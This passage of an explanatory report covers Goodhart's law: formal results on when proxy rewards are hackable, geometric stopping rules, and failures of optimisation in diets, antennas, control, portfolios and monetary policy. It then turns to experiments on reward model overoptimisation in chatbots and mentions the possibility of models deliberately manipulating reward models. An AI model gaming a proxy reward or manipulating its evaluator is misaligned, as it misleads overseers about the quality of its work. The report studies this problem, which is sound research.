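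- *Actual Balance*: in the starting state, some unmentioned feature is above its floor, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state.

If Minimal Balance holds, a state that maximises the proxy cannot also maximise the true value, because every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. If Actual Balance holds, the optimiser eventually reaches a state with a lower true value than the one it started from. The start at (3, 3) satisfies both conditions, since no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, while the start at (2, 2) satisfies only Minimal Balance.

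Neth also suggests two ways to measure the loss. The first compares the outcome with the best possible state, which gives a loss of 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, in the example. Measuring beauty and maximising the true value is the better choice if doing so would use up less than 2.4 in value. The second compares the outcome with the starting state, which gives a loss of 1.75 from (3, 3) and a gain of 0.25 from (2, 2).

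Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion. If the optimiser pushes a feature to its floor, and every state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one, then it follows immediately that optimisation makes things worse. The condition is useful because it identifies the factual claim someone has to defend. For the department, the claim is that research with no originality would be worse than today's research, however many papers came out. This seems right, but the equivalent claim is less obvious for a feature that people would barely miss.

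Neth thinks these results are a problem for applying decision theory in practice, but he grants that they hold only in the long run. They don't specify how fast an optimiser approaches the corner, and a weak optimiser may stop long before it does any harm. However, their conditions require less of the true value than compactness does, since Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, not a numerical scale.

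### Keeping the losses out

In the model, one remedy is to forbid the optimiser from changing anything the proxy leaves out. From (3, 3), it can then raise x but must keep y at 3, so any rise in the proxy raises the true value by the same amount. It stops at (3.58, 3), where the true value is 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64.

Another remedy is for people to change the proxy at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this alone guarantees nothing, because an optimiser might destroy much of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in a measured one. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch the optimiser off at once. But if the optimiser wastes nothing, and cuts unmentioned features only to free up budget for the measured ones, a proxy made of the most sensitive features guarantees an improvement over a short distance, after which people must choose the features again.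 If they combine both remedies, so that at each stage the optimiser trades only the most sensitive features against the least sensitive ones and leaves the rest alone, it converges on the best possible state.

Neth raises the objection that people would have to measure every feature and its sensitivity, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers that people maximise the best proxy they have, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better one. This only requires them to notice the decline, but the decline may come late or have some other cause.

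Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how bad a fixed objective can be without assuming a list of features or floors. They compare a robot that acts at random with an extremely capable robot that maximises a random objective. The first will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second would rearrange the world to suit its objective and would probably destroy most of what people value. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two outcomes. They establish conditions under which a capable enough agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces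 something valuable.

They consider a setting where nearly all possible outcomes are worth next to nothing and the present is worth much more. As with Actual Balance, a lot depends on how good things are now compared with what an indifferent optimiser would leave behind. They also note that most known examples of reward hacking have been benign.

### Is there a proxy that never misleads?

The results so far concern an optimiser that fully maximises the proxy. Training an AI system is gradual and may stop at any point, so its designers might want a stronger assurance that no increase in the proxy can lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine when such an assurance is possible.

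Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two functions are hackable if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it may give the same score to two policies of different true value.

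Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1. If the robot gets 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another but is worth less. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it will rank cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy can also go wrong by ignoring how much each room is worth. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, it is safe to reward them equally, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards aren't safe, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen but are worth only 2.5.

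So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can toss a coin to decide whether to clean a room, the safe proxy in the first case is no longer safe. A policy of cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. A policy of cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days scores only 0.5 on average but is worth 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the robot can choose its probabilities freely. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that some policy's action probabilities can all be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random) is one example. Two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A designer who simplifies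 the true reward in a way that changes the ranking therefore gets a hackable proxy, unless the proxy is constant.

A policy can be described by how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. These visit counts are the coordinates of a point in space, and the policy's total reward is the sum of each count times the reward for that state and action. A reward function therefore defines a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

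Let r₁ and r₂ be the arrows for the proxy and the true reward, keeping only the directions in which policies can actually differ, and scale both to length 1. Let θ be the angle between them, and take a small step in the direction d = r₁ − r₂. The two rewards change at the rates

r₁ · d = 1 − cos θ and r₂ · d = cos θ − 1.

Unless θ is zero, the step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If θ is zero, both rewards rank all policies the same way. The only other exception is a constant reward, which has no arrow.

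The theorem still applies even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic policies, which almost always take the same action in the same state. This is because both sets still leave room to vary a policy in every direction.

The result changes if there are only finitely many policies, for instance because the agent is not allowed to choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They turn the arrow gradually away from the true reward, stopping where any further turn would reverse the ranking of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, so the proxy loses one distinction between policies without reversing any.

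*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one straight line. If they did, every reward function would either rank the policies in order along the line, in one direction or the other, or tie them all. The paper also proves the first theorem again by a more general method.

This result is of limited use to a designer, because the proof starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have, and the proxy may simplify very little. In an environment with two states and two actions, and therefore four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could give two policies the same score, but if it gave three the same score, it had to give all four the same score. For infinite sets in which no policy can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the set, they give one example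 that allows such a proxy and one that doesn't.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to a set of two policies, a reference policy and a new policy that maximises the proxy. If the proxy is unhackable on that set and the new policy scores higher on it than the reference policy, then the new policy is at least as good under the true reward. This doesn't guarantee anything about the agent's behaviour during optimisation, but it may be all that someone deciding whether to deploy the new policy needs to know.

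Hackability is also a weak condition. A single reversed pair of policies is enough, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find it. A proxy that gives every policy's true reward to within 0.01 will usually be hackable, yet by the 2ε bound, maximising it loses at most 0.02 of the true reward. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward. Skalse and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an agent would find such a policy by accident, and give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They accept that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Still, they conclude that learned reward functions "cannot be safely optimized", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem shows that no useful simplification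 is safe for every possible change of policy, but not how often the changes made in training do harm.

### Where the path bends

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use the same geometry to address that question in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the visit counts of all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, like a cube but usually in many more dimensions. The corners are deterministic policies. Maximising a reward means going as far as possible in the direction of its arrow without leaving the polytope.

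Suppose training follows the path that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the shape, that path runs straight along the proxy's arrow. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards' arrows is less than 90 degrees. When the path hits a wall, it turns to follow the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

A balloon floats up in a room whose ceiling rises towards the west at 10 degrees. The proxy is the balloon's height. The true objective increases fastest in a direction 30 degrees east of vertical, so it depends mostly on height but also on how far east the balloon is. While the balloon floats straight up, each metre adds 1 to the proxy and 0.87 to the true objective. When it reaches the ceiling, it starts to slide west, and each metre adds 0.17 to the proxy but subtracts 0.34 from the true objective. If the true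 objective's direction were only 5 degrees east of vertical, each metre along the ceiling would still add 0.09 to it.

The true reward can start to fall at a wall only if the proxy makes a larger angle with the true reward than with the line perpendicular to the wall. Here those angles are 30 and 10 degrees. Neth's example works in much the same way. His proxy and true value point 45 degrees apart, and the budget is a curved wall.

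A policy usually hits many boundaries before it reaches the proxy's maximum. Karwowski and colleagues prove that along the steepest path, the proxy rises more slowly after each turn. Each new boundary is therefore closer to perpendicular to the direction in which the proxy increases fastest, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

To find out how common such falls are, they ran experiments in small artificial environments, including grids in which the agent walks to an exit, grids with a cliff it can fall off, branching trees, and environments with random connections and up to 512 states. In each run they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to get ten proxies. They then computed policies for each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation pressure. Of 30,400 cases, 19.3% showed a Goodhart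 drop, in which the true reward first rose and then fell.

This shows that the effect doesn't need a specially constructed example. The 19.3% isn't an estimate for real AI systems, because nobody designs a proxy by mixing in a random reward. It includes drops of any size, and small drops were the most common. Drops tended to be larger when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wider, and the true reward peaked later when the angle was narrow. Agents that heavily discounted future rewards had smaller drops. The number of states made little difference, but the number of available actions mattered a good deal.

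### A stopping rule and its price

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is at most θ degrees away from the proxy, but not in which direction. A step at an angle α to the proxy's arrow raises the proxy by cos α per unit of distance (with the arrow scaled to length 1). In the worst case, the true reward is at an angle of α + θ to the step, so the true reward falls if α + θ is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos α is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as the proxy gains less than sin θ per unit of distance.

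In the room with the sloping ceiling, sliding west gains 0.17 per metre. The rule stops the balloon at the ceiling when θ is 30 degrees, because sin θ is then 0.5, which is more than 0.17. If θ is 5 degrees, sin θ is only 0.09, so the balloon may carry on.

If θ is right, the true reward never falls along the path. When the proxy's gains shrink from step to step, as they do on the steepest path, the rule also picks the point on the path with the best worst case. In the experiments it prevented every drop. But it has to guard against all the true rewards within θ, and most of them would have kept rising, so it often stops too early. Karwowski and colleagues report how much true reward was lost as a result:

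| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids with rewards at the exits | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

(The ranges cover two ways of applying optimisation pressure, which made little difference.)

In some runs, stopping early increased true reward because it avoided a large drop. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the cases with a drop, and on that line stopping early changes from a loss to a gain when the drop is about a fifth of the range between the worst policy and the best. The line explains less than a quarter of the variation. Even so, stopping early seems to give up too much reward to be worthwhile unless a drop would be disastrous, and they recommend it mainly for cases where avoiding one is essential.

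In practice, the exact steepest path can be computed only in tiny environments, because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, so the experiments used approximations. The designer also needs a value for θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from the amount of training data behind the proxy or by asking experts to judge the true reward directly. If the real angle is wider than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the drop can be as bad as it would have been without the rule.

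## Why do solutions that are optimal on a model fail in the world?

Even with the right objective, a plan can fail because its model wrongly predicts the plan's effects. George Dantzig, the American mathematician who invented the standard method of linear programming, had this problem when he tried to compute his own diet. A linear program looks for the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum, such as the total cost of some foods, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as total calories.

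Finding the cheapest adequate diet was an early test of the simplex method. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls that the economist George Stigler had searched for such a diet and found one that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days computing the exact optimum for Stigler's data on 77 foods. It cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's diet.

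A few years later Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig didn't care about the price this time. He wanted to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day, and he measured how filling a food was by its weight without its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods. The computer's first diet was odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all of it counted as solid food. (Even then, 500 gallons fit into 1,500 calories only if the data gave vinegar almost no calories, so there was a second error or the story grew a little in the telling.)

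After Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, the next diet contained 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people have the sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, and he says that upper bounds on variables in linear programming began this way. Then the computer recommended two pounds of bran a day and, after he capped the bran, two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne then took a few ideas from the computer's menus and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

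The amounts were so extreme because, in a linear program, the tenth pound of a food counts as much towards fullness as the first. If calories were the only limit, the best diet would contain only the food with the most solid weight per calorie. Each extra limit adds at most one more food, so with 500 foods and a few limits, the optimal diet contains large amounts of very few foods. A food whose data contain an error in its favour is likely to be among them. Each of Dantzig's caps removed one absurd answer, but he kept the same measure of fullness, and the next answer scored well on it in another way.

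### Small errors in the data

Missing an optimum slightly can do little harm. In the earlier fertiliser example, a farmer who uses 45 units instead of the ideal 50 gains 24.75 instead of 25, because the curve is flat near its top. A linear program has no flat top, and its solution normally sits at a corner where it meets several limits with nothing to spare, so a slight error in one of those limits can make the plan impossible to carry out.

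Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, measured how often small errors in the data make an optimal solution break a program's limits. They took 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection, and treated coefficients such as 8.598819 as slightly uncertain measurements and simple numbers such as 1 as exact. Then they changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the original optimal solution still respected the limits. In 13 of the 90 programs, it broke at least one limit by more than 50%. *Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, reports a violation of 210,000% for the worst program, PILOT4.

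Most of the programs did not fail this badly, and a test collection is not a random sample of industrial problems. But the 13 failures came from errors smaller than those in most real measurements.

One constraint of PILOT4 shows how such a small error can do this. It requires a sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal solution, one term adds 104,958 and seven others subtract about 104,935, which leaves exactly 23.4. If the coefficients of those seven terms are all 0.1% too small in the model, the terms really subtract another 105, and the sum falls to about −82, a shortfall of 450% of the limit. (A 2002 article gives the error as 0.01%, but the numbers only work with 0.1%.) When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew the errors at random instead, the solution broke the constraint half the time, and 18% of the time it fell short by more than 150%.

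The optimum is fragile because it depends on two enormous quantities that almost cancel, and the objective does not penalise this. The 2ε bound from the start of this report still holds, but it guarantees little here because ε has to cover the error in the result, which can be large even though the errors in the coefficients are tiny.

*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes an antenna made of 40 rings, where the designer chooses how strongly to amplify each one. The antenna should be sensitive in a narrow range of directions and as insensitive as possible in most others. On paper, the optimal design reduces the unwanted sensitivity to 0.018, on a scale where the wanted sensitivity is about 1. If each amplifier is off by at most 0.1%, the unwanted sensitivity rises to somewhere between 97 and 536. For errors this small to have that effect, the rings must make large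 contributions that almost cancel, with magnitudes that add up to more than half a million.

Their remedy is to require that a solution respect the limits for every version of the data in a chosen range, called the uncertainty set. Suppose a constraint is a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, and each coefficient aⱼ may be wrong by up to δⱼ. In the worst case every error pushes the sum upwards, so the robust version is

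Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

The second sum grows with every large quantity, even if another one cancels it, so it heavily penalises a plan that relies on cancellation. This is quite pessimistic, since independent errors rarely all point the same way. A milder version replaces the second sum with a multiple Ω of the standard deviation of the total error. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2), or about one in a million when Ω is 5.24.

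The table gives the unwanted sensitivity of the three antenna designs over 100 random trials. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski built both robust designs to withstand errors of 0.1%, but they also withstand errors of 2%:

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97–536 | 2,469–11,552 |
| Robust, mild version | 0.065 | 0.065–0.066 | 0.066–0.071 |
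| Robust, worst case | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108–0.115 |

The mild version gives up more than two thirds of the theoretical performance, but nobody could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018. The sacrifice is often much smaller. For the NETLIB programs, protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. In another example, the stiffest possible framework of bars for a given load bent 17 times as much under a load only 1% as large in another direction. A robust framework was about 0.2% less stiff under the main load but stayed stiff under a range of small extra loads. Many programs evidently have solutions that are almost as good as the optimum and far less fragile, but an ordinary solver does not take fragility into account.

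### A controller with no safety margin

Control engineers had met the problem earlier, in linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. An LQG controller steers a machine using only noisy measurements of it. One part, the Kalman filter, estimates the machine's current state, and the other sets the control in proportion to that estimate. If the machine is linear, the penalty to be minimised is quadratic, the noise follows a bell curve and the model is exact, no other controller has a lower average penalty.

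When a controller can measure the whole state directly, the optimal design is also guaranteed, under some technical conditions, to keep the machine stable even if its motor is far stronger than the model assumes, or only a little more than half as strong. In 1978 the engineer John Doyle showed that no such guarantee exists when the controller depends on a filter.

Doyle's proof is a small unstable machine with two state variables. Let m be the true strength of the motor divided by its strength in the model, and let d and f measure how strongly the filter and the controller react. The machine can be stable only if

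1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

Both conditions hold when the model is exact and m = 1. But if d and f are both 100, the first fails when the motor is 0.01% too strong, and the second fails when it is about 1% too weak. The gains d and f grow when the designer assumes strong disturbances or penalises deviations heavily, and these choices can make the margin as small as you like. Even with the smallest possible gains, a motor 6.25% too strong makes the machine unstable.

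The optimum here also depends on a cancellation. The first condition contains df − m·df, and these two terms, each about 10,000, cancel only if m is exactly 1. The filter uses the modelled strength of the motor to predict the effect of each command. If that strength is wrong, the filter's errors depend on the controller's commands, and high gains amplify those errors.

Doyle's result rules out a general guarantee of stability margins, but many LQG controllers have comfortable margins. He concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design.

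### Optimal portfolios and equal shares

In finance, the standard method of choosing investments finds the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and risk. An investor has to estimate each asset's expected return, how much it fluctuates and how it moves with the others. For 50 assets, that means estimating 50 expected returns and 1,275 variances and covariances from past prices.

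DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this method and its refinements with putting an equal share of the money into each asset, which requires no estimates. They tested 14 models on seven sets of market data, judging each portfolio on months that weren't used to choose it. None of the models was consistently better than equal shares in return for the risk taken, value to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they also calculated that the basic method would need more than 3,000 months of data to outperform equal shares with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50, while investors often use 120 months.

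An example with two funds shows why the optimum goes wrong. Suppose both really return 5% a year more than cash, both have a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.95. The best portfolio holds equal amounts of each. With ten years of data, the estimated gap between their returns will typically be wrong by about 2 percentage points, so an investor might estimate 6% for one and 4% for the other. Because the funds move almost in step, betting on the gap between them looks like a nearly safe way to make money. The formula therefore gives a portfolio with 440% of her money in the first fund and a bet of 340% against the second. She expects to earn 12.8% a year more than cash. She will really earn 5% more on average, the same as with equal shares, but with a standard deviation of 32% instead of 20%.

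The optimizer's curse explains some of this disappointment, since the method favours assets whose estimates happen to be too high. The formula makes the error worse by taking huge opposite positions in assets that look almost alike.

### When people respond to the policy

In the cases so far, the model had errors before anyone chose a solution. A policy can also make the model it was based on wrong, because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

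Goodhart was working at the Bank of England when he made the remark that became his law. British data from the 1960s showed a fairly steady relationship between interest rates, people's incomes and the amount of money they held. This suggested that the Bank could slow money growth by raising interest rates, and in 1971 it lifted its ceilings on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead. Money then grew much faster than the equations had predicted. Banks could now compete for deposits, so when interest rates rose they paid more on deposits too, and customers had little reason to move their money elsewhere.

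The 1971 reform changed the banking system at the same time as the policy, so this was not a clean test of the law. Better evidence came in late 1973, when the authorities began to penalise banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Banks avoided the penalty partly by guaranteeing loans that companies took directly from investors, since these loans did not count as money. When the government abolished the penalty in 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks' books, and the measured money supply jumped.

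In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas made a general argument about this kind of failure, now known as the Lucas critique. The relationships in an economic model summarise how people behaved under past policies. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the relationships that economists used to predict its effects, even when nobody is cheating.

One of Lucas's examples was the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. In a simple version, unemployment (in per cent) is

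u = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

so inflation lowers unemployment only if it takes people by surprise. Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years and people expect 2%. A central bank that studies the small surprises in its records will conclude that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. If it wants to minimise the square of unemployment plus the square of inflation, it will choose 2.8% inflation. It predicts unemployment of 5.6% and a cost of 39.2, compared with 40 before. But people come to expect 2.8%, unemployment returns to 6%, and the cost rises to 43.8.

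The bank may now fit its model to the new data and optimise again. It chooses 2.96%, then 2.99%, and ends up at 3%. There, its model correctly predicts unemployment, and no other rate looks better on the data. The bank's loss is now 45, higher than when it started. A bank that took people's expectations into account from the beginning would have chosen zero inflation, with a loss of 36.

### Stable points and optimal points

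Machine-learning researchers have defined this distinction precisely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for the settings of a predictive model, D(θ) for the data that result when people use it, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a case z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

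PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ).

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model has the lowest average loss on the data it brings about, when those data are held fixed, so retraining on them returns the same model. In the inflation example, 3% is stable and zero is optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

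Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a version about loans, with numbers added here, a bank has two equally common kinds of applicant. If it gave everyone the same score, 70% of the risky kind and 30% of the safe kind would default. Scores affect defaults, so when the bank predicts 70% for the risky kind, 74% of them default. It retrains, predicts 74% and sees 74.8%. The predictions settle at 75%, where they match the default rate. If the bank instead minimises its performative risk, it predicts 83% for the risky kind, and 77% default. This prediction is too high, but the average squared error across both groups falls from 0.188 to 0.183, because the new predictions push both groups towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Risky borrowers are worse off in the optimal case, so minimising prediction error is a questionable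 proxy for what a lender or a society wants.

Repeated retraining doesn't always lead to a stable prediction. Suppose a traffic app forecasts the number of cars on a bridge, and some drivers stay away when the forecast is high. If the true number is 150 minus half the forecast, a forecast of 100 is stable because it results in 100 cars. An app that starts at 110 and then always forecasts the previous day's number will move to 95, then 102.5, and get closer to 100. If drivers react more strongly and the true number is 250 minus 1.5 times the forecast, a forecast of 100 still results in 100 cars, but an app that starts at 110 will move to 85, then 122.5, and get further from 100 each day.

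Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also show that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data change too sharply. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal without such conditions.

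### How the fields replied, and when the replies work

Most of these fields kept optimising but changed the problem they solved. Dantzig's caps are the simplest example. Setting a cap requires knowing what range is sensible, but not how large the errors are. In the example with two funds, an investor who isn't allowed to bet against either fund puts all her money into the first. Her standard deviation is then 20%, barely more than with equal shares, even though her estimates are as bad as before. Caps work well when someone can recognise an absurd solution before anyone acts on it, but badly when there are many flaws and each one shows up only after the previous one is fixed.

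Robust optimisation protects a plan only against errors inside the uncertainty set. A diet that was robust to errors of 0.1% would still have included the vinegar, because the error in its entry was far larger, covering almost all of the bottle's contents. If the set is too large, the plan becomes too cautious. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski stress that the milder version also requires good reason to believe that the errors are random and light-tailed. The basic method assumes that all decisions must be final before the true data are known, and that no limit may be broken. A manager who can adjust the plan later, or pay a small fine for exceeding a limit, may not need so much protection.

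As Doyle suggested at the end of his paper, control engineers can recover some margin by designing the filter for more noise than there really is. If the disturbance in his example acted only where the motor does, a controller designed for modest noise would tolerate a motor about 8% too strong. One designed for a disturbance a million times as intense would tolerate a motor six times too strong, but it would no longer be optimal for the real noise. Whether the method works also depends on where the disturbance enters. In Doyle's original example, it acts on both state variables at once, and assuming more of it makes the margin even smaller.

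The usual reply to the Lucas critique is to model how people make decisions and work out how they would respond to each policy. This helps only if their aims and constraints stay the same when policy changes, and if the model of their choices is right. Performative prediction has a similar remedy. Miller and colleagues identify conditions on the loss and on people's responses under which the performative risk is convex, so one can search for the optimal model directly instead of retraining towards a stable one. This still requires learning how people respond, which may mean testing models on them.

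Investors who know enough about the errors and the assets can shrink their estimates towards a common average, as in the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* included several such corrections among its 14 models. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* notes that how well the early corrections perform depends on sample size.

Equal weighting is the same as shrinking the estimates until every asset looks the same. With the two funds, if the risks are known and all the money stays invested, betting on the estimated gap pays off on average only when the true gap is larger than the typical error in estimating it. That error is about 2 percentage points with ten years of data and 1 point with forty. Equal shares therefore do best when the assets are similar and there are few years of data.

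Researchers still dispute whether this describes real markets. *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* reports an objection by Kritzman, Page and Turkington that the optimised portfolios lost because researchers gave them bad forecasts, taken from the previous five or ten years. Over the five years before February 2009, large US companies returned an average of −5.66% and bonds about 3%, and no sensible investor would have expected that to continue. Kritzman, Page and Turkington found that optimised portfolios won when the forecasts came from longer samples, or even from rough but plausible guesses.

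The objection is fair, but it implies that the optimiser needs better forecasts than it can get by mechanically using recent data. The same article cites work by Hsu and colleagues, who found that most of the advantage claimed for optimised portfolios disappears after correcting for researchers trying many methods and reporting the best results. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and again found no method that systematically beat equal shares.

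Even equal weighting requires some judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as one asset. An investor with two bond funds and three stock funds puts 60% into stocks if she splits her money equally among the five funds, and 50% if she first splits it equally between bonds and stocks.

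## What happens when AI systems are optimised hard against a proxy?

To observe overoptimisation, an experimenter needs to know how good a chatbot's answers really are, and collecting enough human judgements to measure this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people to judge the answers. Their models are several generations old, but later researchers still build on their curves.

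### A large model as the judge

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and treated its scores as the true value, which they called the gold reward. For each of 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, they marked the one with the higher gold reward as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. They used each smaller model as a proxy, optimising a chatbot against it and tracking the chatbot's gold reward.

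The researchers applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to a question and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot to make it more likely to write high-scoring answers. In both cases they measured the pressure by the KL divergence from the original policy.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The original policy is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n answers lands at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n,

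KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

As the pressure increased, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward R well:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula can't hold for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

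### Where the peak comes

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the position and height of each peak:

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| All gains lost | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. For illustration, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n sampling peaks at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers, with a gold reward of 1.25. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.16, the peak moves to about 47,000 answers and a gold reward of 1.56. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow a much wider search, with only a small gain in gold reward.

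The amount of data mattered too. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that point, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. The size of the chatbot mattered less. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

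KL divergence was a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar.

If the proxy's errors had followed a bell curve and been independent of the gold reward, the gold reward would have kept rising, as in the earlier hiring example. Gao and colleagues think that most of the fall came from the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This explanation is plausible, and they had seen very long answers in other experiments, but they did not test it separately here.

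### Problems with an artificial judge

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a much higher proxy score, but its gold reward was −0.34. The best of 30,000 said the answer was a pothole, and its gold reward was 0.55.

Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model was wrong here too. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, not how far either departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that human judges sometimes choose answers that only appear good, which would be a further source of overoptimisation. The gold and proxy models had the same architecture, so they may have shared some mistakes. The gold reward cannot reveal those, so the curves may understate overoptimisation.

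The chatbots were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

### What later experiments changed

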